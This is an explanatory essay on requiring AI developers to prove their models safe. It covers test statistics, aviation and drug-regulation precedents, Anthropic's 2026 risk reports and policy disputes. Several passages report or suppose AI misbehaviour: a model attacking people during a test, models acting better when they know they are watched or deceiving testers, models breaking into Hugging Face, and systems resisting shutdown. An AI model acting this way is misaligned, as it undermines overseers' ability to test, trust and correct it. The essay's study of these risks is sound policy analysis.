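In 2023 Akash Wasil argued in a blog post that developers should have to show beyond a reasonable doubt that their models are safe. One commenter replied that this would in effect ban all AI development, because nobody knows what a proof of safety would look like. The commenter didn't expect a looser version to work either. It might lead to a 6,000-page "proof" that only companies with compliance departments could write, or to a narrow guarantee, such as one that a model will never output a racial slur. Another reader supported Wasil but preferred the phrase "burden of evidence". That reader expected that in practice developers would report that they had spent a certain amount looking for problems and hadn't found any.

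The two readers had very different standards of proof in mind. No developer could meet a standard close to certainty, but if the rule required only a report of effort, any developer could comply, even with a dangerous model. So whether the rule would be a ban depends on how low a risk developers can demonstrate with the evidence they have.

### Three hundred thousand clean tests

If a model passes all n tests, the testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n, as long as the tests are independent and representative of real use. This is because a model that fails with probability p passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 tests without a failure.

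A developer can run 300,000 short tests; Anthropic had more than 140,000 hacking test runs to review in July. But the illustrative limit of 1 in 100,000 from Wasil and colleagues is for catastrophes, not bad answers. If it applies to each year of a model's use, one trial is a year of use by all the model's users, and the developer would need 300,000 such years without a catastrophe.

Testing only the dangerous requests helps, but it still takes too many tests. Suppose 1,000 people a year seriously try to get a model's help with a biological weapon, and any success leads to a catastrophe. To keep the yearly risk of catastrophe to 1 in 100,000, each attempt can have at most a 1 in 100 million chance of success. Showing that would take 300 million tests with no successes. Each test would also have to imitate a determined attacker, who might work on the problem for days.

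AI tests are rarely independent, because testers often create many questions by rewording a few. If 300,000 questions are rewordings of 300, and the model treats every version of a question alike, the developer has in effect run 300 tests and can claim only that the failure rate is below 1 in 100.

The tests aren't representative either. Attackers keep trying until something works rather than choosing requests at random, and if they publish the method, it may work nearly every time for anyone who copies it. Clymer and colleagues point out that evaluators may put less effort into finding such methods than a model's users do collectively. Some inputs that cause terrible behavior may be too rare to come up in tests but still come up in use. A model may also behave better when it recognizes that it's being tested.

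### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers ran into these limits decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years to produce a failure. They also asked whether engineers could save time by fixing each bug they found and extrapolating the improvement. Using data from six programs, they calculated that it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years just to find the last bug that had to be fixed.

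Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if you know nothing about a system except that it has run for 1,000 hours without failing, you should give it only even odds of running for another 1,000. To be more confident, you need some other reason to trust the system, and evidence for that reason.

A good track record with earlier products is weak evidence that the next one will be safe. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula in which a method that has produced 20 safe products out of 20 has about a 1 in 22 chance of producing an unsafe one next, if you started with no idea how good the method was. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error once in 5,000 years of running. If a million copies of a program are running, a fault like that causes an error about every two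 days.

Faster computers let engineers simulate far more use than they could in 1993. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their 1993 paper, but noted that other doubts then matter more, such as whether testers can trust the program that marks the answers. AI developers face the same doubt because they often use one model to grade another. If both models have the same blind spot, 300,000 tests can all appear to pass despite failures.

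Regulators still let software fly planes. The limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours did not apply to software faults, so regulators checked whether the manufacturer had followed good software development practices. Littlewood and Strigini paraphrased this position as requiring a very low failure probability and then, since nobody can prove that software meets this requirement, accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification".

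People who want developers to prove safety can cite this as a precedent for a burden of proof that doesn't amount to a ban. But the precedent is awkward for them, because regulators accepted evidence of careful work instead of evidence of safety. That approach has worked well for airliners, although badly designed software contributed to both 737 MAX crashes. The practices also came from decades of investigating accidents, and nobody can learn to prevent human extinction that way.

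### Infants, jails and honest robbers

Developers don't have to rely on counting failures to show that a system is safe. If it clearly can't cause a particular harm, nobody needs to test it 300,000 times to show that it won't. Clymer and colleagues divide the arguments a developer could make into four types, and compare them to reasons for thinking that a robber won't steal a diamond.

In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, just as an infant couldn't steal the diamond. In a control argument, the developer claims that its restrictions prevent the model from causing a catastrophe it might otherwise be able to cause, just as jail keeps a robber from reaching the diamond. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model could cause a catastrophe but won't, because it reliably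 behaves as intended. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgment of an AI adviser that is at least as credible as a human expert, much as the diamond's owner might rely on the head of a security firm.

Inability arguments are the easiest to make today, and they can be very strong. The developer picks tasks that are easier than causing a catastrophe but require some of the same skills. It then trains the model on those tasks to bring out any abilities it doesn't normally show. If the model still fails by a wide margin, it is probably safe even if somebody later gives it better tools.

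But inability arguments get weaker as models improve, because many abilities are both useful and dangerous. A model that can find security flaws for a bank can also find them for a thief. Clymer and colleagues expect that a system able to do half of a large economy's cognitive work could probably also support itself financially and copy itself across the internet. A developer that wants to sell such a system will need an argument other than inability.

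The alternatives are less ready. Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen specific arguments on how soon developers could use them, how strong they could be, and whether they would still work for very powerful systems. None received the highest rating on all three.

Anthropic has already tried something close to deference. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and published the model's review of the company's August 2026 risk report. This could be an easy way to find mistakes. But Mythos 5 was one of the models the report covered, and it had tried to attack real people during a test in July. Its approval is weak evidence until someone has shown by other means that the model is trustworthy.

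Developers can also combine arguments. If two safeguards each stop 99% of dangerous requests and fail independently, only 1 request in 10,000 gets past both. About 300 tests without a failure are enough to show that a safeguard fails less than 1% of the time, so combining safeguards looks like a way to avoid running huge numbers of tests.

Safeguards tend to fail on the same requests. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote different versions of the same program. The versions failed together more often than chance would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose two safeguards always stop the easiest 98% of dangerous requests, but each independently misses half of the other 2%. Each still stops 99% overall, but 1 dangerous request in 200 gets past both. That is 50 times the 1 in 10,000 predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates.

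### Anthropic's February 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, is one of the most detailed attempts by any developer to argue that its models are safe. One part is about the risk that AI automates scientific research, including AI research itself. Anthropic worries that this could give one country a decisive lead or cause people to lose control of AI. It rated the risk of such a catastrophe from its models "very low", because Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was far from able to do all the work. This is an inability argument, and Anthropic gave five pieces of evidence for it:

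| Evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard software engineering problems | Solved about 21 of 45 on average |
| First internal set of AI research tasks | At or near the maximum score on most tasks |
| Second internal set of AI research tasks | Scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 at which Anthropic could no longer rule out the ability of an entry-level researcher |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | None thought it more likely than not that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months |
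| Speed of improvement across models | Roughly steady over the past year, but with low confidence |

The two sets of research tasks no longer supported the claim, which left the survey as the main evidence. A model that gets nearly full marks may be much better than the tasks can measure, and on the second set Opus 4.6 had exceeded Anthropic's own threshold.

The survey was weaker than it looked. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that five of the 16 employees at first gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had misunderstood the question or changed their minds on reflection, though one never gave a direct answer. The lowest option on the form was a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 49%.

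METR also found a gap in the argument. Research could speed up enormously without full automation, for example if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction. So even conclusive evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace Anthropic's researchers wouldn't have ruled out the danger.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of other evidence. It had run its own tests of the model, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. A regulator deciding before release couldn't have used the evidence from those months of public use, so one as careful as METR might well have told Anthropic to wait.

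The wait might have been short. In a few weeks, Anthropic could have surveyed more people, worded the questions neutrally and added an option for a chance below 1%, as METR suggested. Anthropic also had useful unpublished evidence, such as examples of the model's mistakes. In this case, a burden of persuasion might have led to a better survey rather than a ban.

But a better survey wouldn't get anywhere near 1 in 100,000. Anthropic gave no probability for this risk and wrote that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood", and a regulator can't compare "very low" with a numerical limit.

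Verbal ratings also make changes in risk hard to interpret. In August Anthropic raised its rating for a different risk, misaligned behavior in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web adds that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". A reader can't tell whether Anthropic's estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold. The August report broke this risk into probabilities to multiply, but it rated those in words too. Two "low" probabilities multiply to 1 in 100 if "low" means 10%, or 1 in 10,000 if it means 1%.

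### How long the argument lasted

In February Anthropic judged that its models could neither fully automate nor dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). By then Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", and METR agreed.

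In November, Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had probably crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. A few days later, Anthropic said in its amended share-sale filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. The February argument may still be correct about Opus 4.6, but within nine months Anthropic could no longer use it for its newest models.

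Trustworthiness arguments can have the same problem as inability arguments. In another part of the February report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals of its own, but this argument depended partly on the claim that the model wasn't capable enough to deceive the people testing it. Better models could undermine that claim too.

A published argument can also have a flaw that nobody has noticed. The February report listed real-time filters among Anthropic's protections against biological weapons. In August the company disclosed that the filters hadn't run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, about 133 million chats. Contractors pose much less danger than the general public, so this may not have added much risk. But a regulator that approved the safety case in February would have relied on a protection that was only partly in place.

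### If nobody can prove it, should it wait?

Some advocates of the burden agree that it would stop some systems, and think it should. Wasil admitted in 2023 that nobody had concrete answers about what evidence would be enough, and wrote that until companies had them, "we should err on the side of caution". On this view, people who object that the burden amounts to a ban are admitting that developers don't know whether their systems are safe, and it would be strange to exempt developers from showing that their products won't kill everyone because they don't know how to show it.

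This reply is convincing for a system that could plausibly cause a catastrophe. It doesn't work for every AI model, but the rule Wasil and colleagues propose covers only highly capable ones.

Others would rather set a standard that developers can meet and raise it as models become more capable. Littlewood and Strigini say there are three options when nobody can show that software meets a very strict requirement: deploy it with limited confidence, don't deploy it, or relax the requirement, at least at first. They want any decision to relax the requirement to be an open political one about acceptable risk, so that engineers aren't under pressure to claim more than their evidence shows. They also say that what people can prove about software depends on the system and the evidence they can collect, and that there is no fixed limit such as 1 in 10,000.

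Developers have sometimes accepted a version of this burden. In October 2025, Anthropic wrote that its policy committed it to making an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. The commitment applied only to future models above a certain capability level, so Anthropic apparently expected to be able to make such a case when it reached that level.

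### A filter, a ban or a formality

Whether a developer could meet the burden depends heavily on the limit, as an invented example shows. Suppose developers want to release four systems. The second column gives the lowest risk of catastrophe that each developer can demonstrate.

| System | Lowest risk shown | Limit of 1 in 100,000 | Limit of 1 in 1,000 | Limit of 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model far from any dangerous ability | 1 in 1 million | Release | Release | Release |
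| Popular chatbot with strong safeguards | 1 in 2,000 | Wait | Release | Release |
| New frontier model | 1 in 200 | Wait | Wait | Release |
| System that could automate AI research | 1 in 20 | Wait | Wait | Release |

Only the middle limit is a useful filter. The small model is the only system allowed under a limit of 1 in 100,000, and every system passes under a limit of 1 in 10.

The limit should depend on how much people stand to gain and lose, so it would be a mistake to choose the middle one just because some developers can meet it. A developer's inability to prove that a model is safe doesn't make the model less dangerous. If the industry released 50 models a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 5% a year. Anyone who finds that unacceptable should want a stricter limit, even if it stops every new frontier model.

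But the true risks may be far lower than the figures in the table, which reflect only what developers can show. If the new frontier model's true chance of causing a catastrophe is 1 in a million, for example, the middle limit would block it only because the evidence is poor.

Legislators could try to reduce such mistakes by requiring less confidence. Lowering it from 95% to 50% cuts the number of clean tests needed to meet a limit of 1 in 100,000 from 300,000 to about 70,000. Keeping 95% but loosening the limit to 1 in 1,000 cuts the number to 3,000. Whether the rule lets some developers through or stops them all therefore depends more on the limit than on the required confidence.

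A trial Anthropic ran in 2025 shows how a safety test can clear one model but not another. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and experts graded the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25%. Those who also had Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, or 1.7 times as much, and those with the stronger Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.5 times as much. Anthropic's threshold for stricter protections was 2.8 times the internet-only average. Given the reported margins of error, Sonnet 4 was clearly below the threshold, at 1.2 to 2.1 times, but Opus 4 could have been on either side, at 2.0 to 3.0 times. Anthropic resolved that doubt in favor of safety by giving Opus 4 the stricter protections.

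The trial measured help with a plan, not the chance of an attack, and Anthropic didn't repeat it for Opus 4.6. But the trial suggests that a law could set thresholds for particular abilities without requiring anyone to calculate the probability of a catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues recommend turning safety arguments into specific requirements like these where possible. For example, a developer might have to show either that its model can't copy itself across the internet, or that the weights are secure and somebody is monitoring what the model does.

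They also want regulators to tolerate a lower probability of harm when the harm would be worse. This is sensible, but it makes the rule stricter just as inability arguments stop working. A standard that only screens today's chatbots could effectively ban much more powerful systems unless research on the other arguments catches up. Advocates may see this as an advantage because it would give companies a strong reason to fund that research, but the incentive works only if companies think they could eventually meet the standard.

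The law should therefore define what counts as passing and leave developers some choice of evidence. Another reader of Wasil's post worried that it may be harder to detect a deceptive model than to train one that isn't deceptive. If regulators accepted only tests of the finished model, they might reject a developer that had found a safe way to train it. Wasil replied that regulators should accept evidence about the training method too.

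Flexibility also makes it easier for a weak argument to be approved. Clymer and colleagues recommend that independent experts write a "risk case" against each system, and that the regulator decide after hearing both sides. The idea comes from Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into a British military Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case but caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. An expert assigned to challenge Anthropic's February report might have asked whether the filters were running on all of the company's traffic. Clymer and colleagues would also have auditors keep checking after a system is approved, and withdraw the approval if the argument no longer holds.

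## What would the requirement cost, and who would pay?

If developers have to wait whenever the evidence is unclear, some safe systems will reach people late. Any approval rule can delay a safe product or let a dangerous one through. Requiring stronger evidence makes dangerous approvals rarer but needless delays more common.

People notice dangerous products much more easily. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat after its laboratory checked the flavor, appearance and fragrance but not the toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze. More than 100 people died, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for official approval of frontier AI models. The next year, Congress made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

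Nobody can list the people who die because a drug comes late. They die of their disease, and their families may never hear of the treatment. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) says these victims lie in an "invisible graveyard", which gives the FDA a reason to be too cautious. An AI regulator would have the same reason. The public would blame it for approving a model that helped start a pandemic, but few people would notice if it delayed a model that would have helped a laboratory find a cancer drug.

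In the earlier example of 1,000 models, putting the burden of persuasion on developers stopped 15 more dangerous releases and delayed 200 safe models. As a rough comparison, if each delay costs the public $1 billion in lost benefits, the rule is worthwhile when a dangerous release does more than about $13 billion in harm on average. If the delays last ten times as long and cost ten times as much, the threshold rises to about $133 billion. A model with a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion pandemic does $100 billion in harm on average, so stopping it would justify the short delays but not the long ones.

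### The drugs that never appeared

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate how many new drugs were lost to stricter regulation. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Peltzman fitted a statistical model to the years before the change and used it to predict how many drugs companies would have introduced without the new requirement. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a critical account of the agency, gives his prediction as 41 a year. Companies introduced about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970, down from 42 a year between 1951 and 1962.

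According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), Peltzman also concluded that the law doubled the cost of developing a drug without making ineffective drugs any less common, and that it imposed a net cost of $300–400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

The law probably didn't cause the whole decline. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States, but it also fell about threefold in Britain, which had much looser rules. This suggests that the law roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug and that something else, perhaps a shortage of easy discoveries, explains the rest. A simple count of drugs also gives a minor variation on an old medicine the same weight as a breakthrough.

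The main limitation of applying Peltzman's study to AI is that it examined a requirement to prove that drugs work, and nobody is proposing that AI developers prove their models are useful. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, the study compared the benefit of keeping ineffective drugs off the market with the loss of effective ones. When drug companies had to show only safety, reviews took about seven months on average, and by the end of the 1950s companies were introducing new drugs at a record rate. That is encouraging for a safety-only rule, but proving that a frontier model is safe may be much harder than proving that a drug was safe in the 1950s.

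### Deadlines and different standards

Regulators can speed up when the victims of delay become visible. In 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters because patients were dying while they waited for drugs. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for meeting target dates. Approval times roughly halved over the next decade. *Peltzman Revisited* found that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits".

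Deadlines can also lead to worse decisions. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that the FDA approved unusually many drugs just before its target dates. Those drugs were more likely than others to have safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed the finding. An AI regulator would need enough staff to meet its deadlines without rushing. Fees from developers could pay for them. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a new drug with clinical data, and a frontier developer could easily afford a similar fee.

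A regulator can also avoid needless delays by asking for less evidence where delay does more harm. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, used data on the burden of different diseases to estimate the harm from approving a useless drug and from rejecting a good one, then looked for the trial design with the lowest expected harm. Drug trials usually allow a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing. In an earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated that the best figure for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, was 27.9%. For prostate cancer, which kills a smaller share of patients, even 2.5% was too lenient.

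An AI law could also use different standards, since the limit B/(B + L) depends on what people would gain and lose from each system. A model that could speed up cancer research deserves more tolerance than a slightly better chatbot with the same dangers. But pancreatic cancer patients have little to lose and accept the risk for themselves, while a frontier model could also kill people who never agreed to the risk and stood to gain nothing from it.

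### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined whether the FDA's approach would suit AI in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a combination of required experiments and a license that depends at least partly on the results. They concluded that a simple version would fit frontier AI poorly, for four reasons:

- It is hard to define the product that needs approval.
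- Nobody knows enough about the possible harms to give them reliable probabilities.
- Harm may spread from one place or person to others.
- Several companies may share the work of building, adapting and deploying a system.

The FDA approves a particular pill for a particular condition, but an AI model and its uses can change after approval. One company might retrain the model, another might connect it to the internet, and a third might sell it to hospitals. If each change needs its own approval, the delays add up, but if none does, people may use a system the regulator never examined.

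*Certified Safe* is more hopeful because few companies can afford to build dangerous models and most of them follow similar steps. It borrows from aviation, where the regulator and the manufacturer agree on tests for each design. A developer would need permission to start training a model. During training, the regulator would specify the requirements for that model and the developer would plan an experiment for each. This would help with products that don't fit a standard set of tests. But *Certified Safe* acknowledges that someone still has to invent reliable experiments and write a complete list of requirements. Carpenter and Ezell think better testing and experience with other AI rules could help overcome the problems they identify. That is a reason to start with the most dangerous models and expand later, if at all.

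Requiring approval also gives companies a stronger reason to comply than fines do. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) points out that rich technology companies often treat fines as a budget item. A drug company that produces poor evidence can't sell its drug.

### Who can afford to comply?

Axios reported that David Sacks has called Amodei's November plan for federal legislation "regulatory capture", which usually means that companies have gained control of the rules that are supposed to restrain them. In September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily if they wanted to, and to stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks would rely on product liability and market pressure instead of an approval process. But no developer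 could pay the damages from the largest disasters.

Sacks's worry about competition is still reasonable. A $20 million safety case would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but double the cost of a $20 million one. Drug regulation provides some evidence too. Reason reports that, by Peltzman's estimate, the 1962 law reduced competition enough to cost consumers an extra $50 million a year. *Peltzman Revisited* found that after the government began making it easier to sell generic drugs in 2017, more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell.

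Lawmakers can avoid much of this cost by covering only the most capable models. Sacks wrote that some ideas in Anthropic's leaked bill "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He objected to the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. The leading models use about 10²⁷, or 100 times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). *Certified Safe* found that the computing power used to train leading models had grown more than fourfold a year since 2017. If a start-up trains with 10²⁴ operations now and that number grows fourfold a year, it would cross the threshold in about 20 months.

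Raising the threshold every year would spare the start-up but could also exempt a dangerous model, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computing power. It might be better to keep a fairly low threshold and let developers leave the process early if a cheap test shows that their model fails badly at every dangerous task. Such a model doesn't need a $20 million safety case. The government could run the test for free and publish the arguments it accepts so small companies could reuse them.

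With a narrow rule, the leading company would also bear much of the burden of delay. If it is three months ahead and its review takes four, a rival may have a similar model by the time the leader can release its own, and could learn from the evidence the regulator accepted. So the rule could help companies near the frontier catch up, even if it makes it harder for new companies to reach it. The leader would lose less if it could use the model internally while it waited, which is another reason for the rule to cover internal use.

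### Competition from abroad

American law can require foreign companies to get approval before selling a model in the United States, as it does with drugs. But it can't stop a foreign developer from publishing a model's weights or a criminal from downloading them.

The best open-weight models are Chinese and not far behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

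Suppose an American regulator holds back a model with dangerous hacking skills for a year. For the first six or seven months, fewer people can get those skills. After that, criminals can download a foreign model with the same skills, but American hospitals still can't use the American model to find flaws in their own software until the year ends.

The regulator could deal with this by asking how much danger the American model would add to what is already available. Once an equally capable open-weight model is public, a closely monitored American one might add very little, and its developer could present that as evidence. The developer should be able to use this argument only about misuse, and only when the other model is as capable. Otherwise each company could excuse its own model by pointing to another company's.

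Foreign competition is a weaker objection when the danger is that a model escapes control. An American model that might escape is just as dangerous even if a Chinese one might escape six months later. Preventing the first escape would still help, as long as the delay doesn't put a less careful developer in the lead. Lasting protection against either danger would probably need an agreement with China.

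### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Officials with the power to block models could also use it against companies they dislike. Critics of approval can point to a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, but the company refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Secretary Pete Hegseth said that if Anthropic did not agree by February 27, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or possibly invoke a law that would treat it as essential to national security.

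Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even on work unrelated to the military.

On August 27 federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) also found that the government had denied the company a proper chance to respond and that the designation was arbitrary. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. According to MeriTalk, the ruling left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

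Four weeks later, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. At the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority had stressed how unpredictable AI models are, and one called Claude "a fundamental black box". The third judge called the department's decision "a spectacular overreach", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports.

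This should worry people who want developers to bear the burden of persuasion. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. There is some doubt about every frontier model, so if doubt is enough to refuse approval, an official can nearly always find a respectable reason to refuse a company that has criticized the president. That would be harder if the official had to prove that the model was dangerous.

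The dispute was about military purchasing, though, and the designations didn't stop Anthropic from selling Claude to the public. Officials used powers they already had, as they did when they imposed export controls on Fable. So rejecting a safety law wouldn't prevent this sort of abuse, and a law with clear criteria might make it easier to recognize. In July the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the government had evaluated and withheld some models under Trump's June order without anyone knowing what had made them too dangerous. It expects any vetting system to lead to political interference and capture by companies. Published standards and written reasons would reduce the danger of political interference, since outsiders could see whether a company's rivals had won approval with similar evidence.

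Court review would help too, but it may be too slow. Anthropic filed its Washington case on March 9 and asked for an emergency pause, which the court refused in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court did not rule until September 25. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely. Even if Anthropic eventually wins, a model blocked for that long might be out of date.

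An AI law could therefore give developers a court hearing within weeks. The court could ask whether the regulator followed its published standards and treated similar companies alike. It wouldn't have to decide whether the model was dangerous, a question that would put the burden of proof back on the government. Congress could also rule out some reasons for refusal. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) describes language in a defense bill that would forbid designating an American company as a supply-chain risk because it declined contract terms. A safety law could similarly forbid regulators from considering a developer's politics, public statements or government contracts.

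### Preparing for harm instead

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rather make society better at withstanding harm, which they call resilience, than restrict who can build or release AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that licenses for powerful models would be hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build them is already widespread. They add that licensing would leave a few companies in control of these models, so a single failure could do more damage. They also think a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they consider catastrophic loss of control a speculative risk.

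In a 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan apply this to misuse. Software that finds security flaws faster than any person has been freely available for years, and defenders use it to repair their systems. They want governments to help schools, hospitals and power grids do the same with AI. They also suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully and tracking dangerous materials more closely, to guard against biological weapons. These measures would help whether the attacker used an American model, a Chinese model or no model.

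They also cite the US government's limits on exporting encryption software in the 1990s as an example of needless restriction. The government worried that the software might help criminals, and it opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that delaying a release for evaluation could give defenders time to prepare, if the evaluation is done well. But they object that open-weight models are only months behind, so a government that relied on restrictions would have to keep tightening them. They ask advocates of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop. That request is fair, and Congress could answer it with a law that lists the dangerous abilities it covers and requires a vote in Congress before more are added.

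Resilience is a better answer to misuse than to loss of control. Hospitals can repair their software, but it is hard to say what they should do about an AI system that is better than they are at finding new flaws and resists being shut down. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to test a system on less important work before they trust it with important decisions. Customers would then decide whether the system had met an informal burden of proof. But when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, one of them was unreleased, so customers had not had a chance to judge it.

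The two approaches also differ in who pays. Kapoor and Narayanan see it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but this leaves taxpayers, hospitals and schools to pay for defenses against products that others profit from. A fee on frontier developers could cover some of this. They also admit that the US government has been bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires. An approval agency would need competent officials too, but far fewer of them. Even a short delay would give hospitals some time to repair their software before criminals get the same tools.
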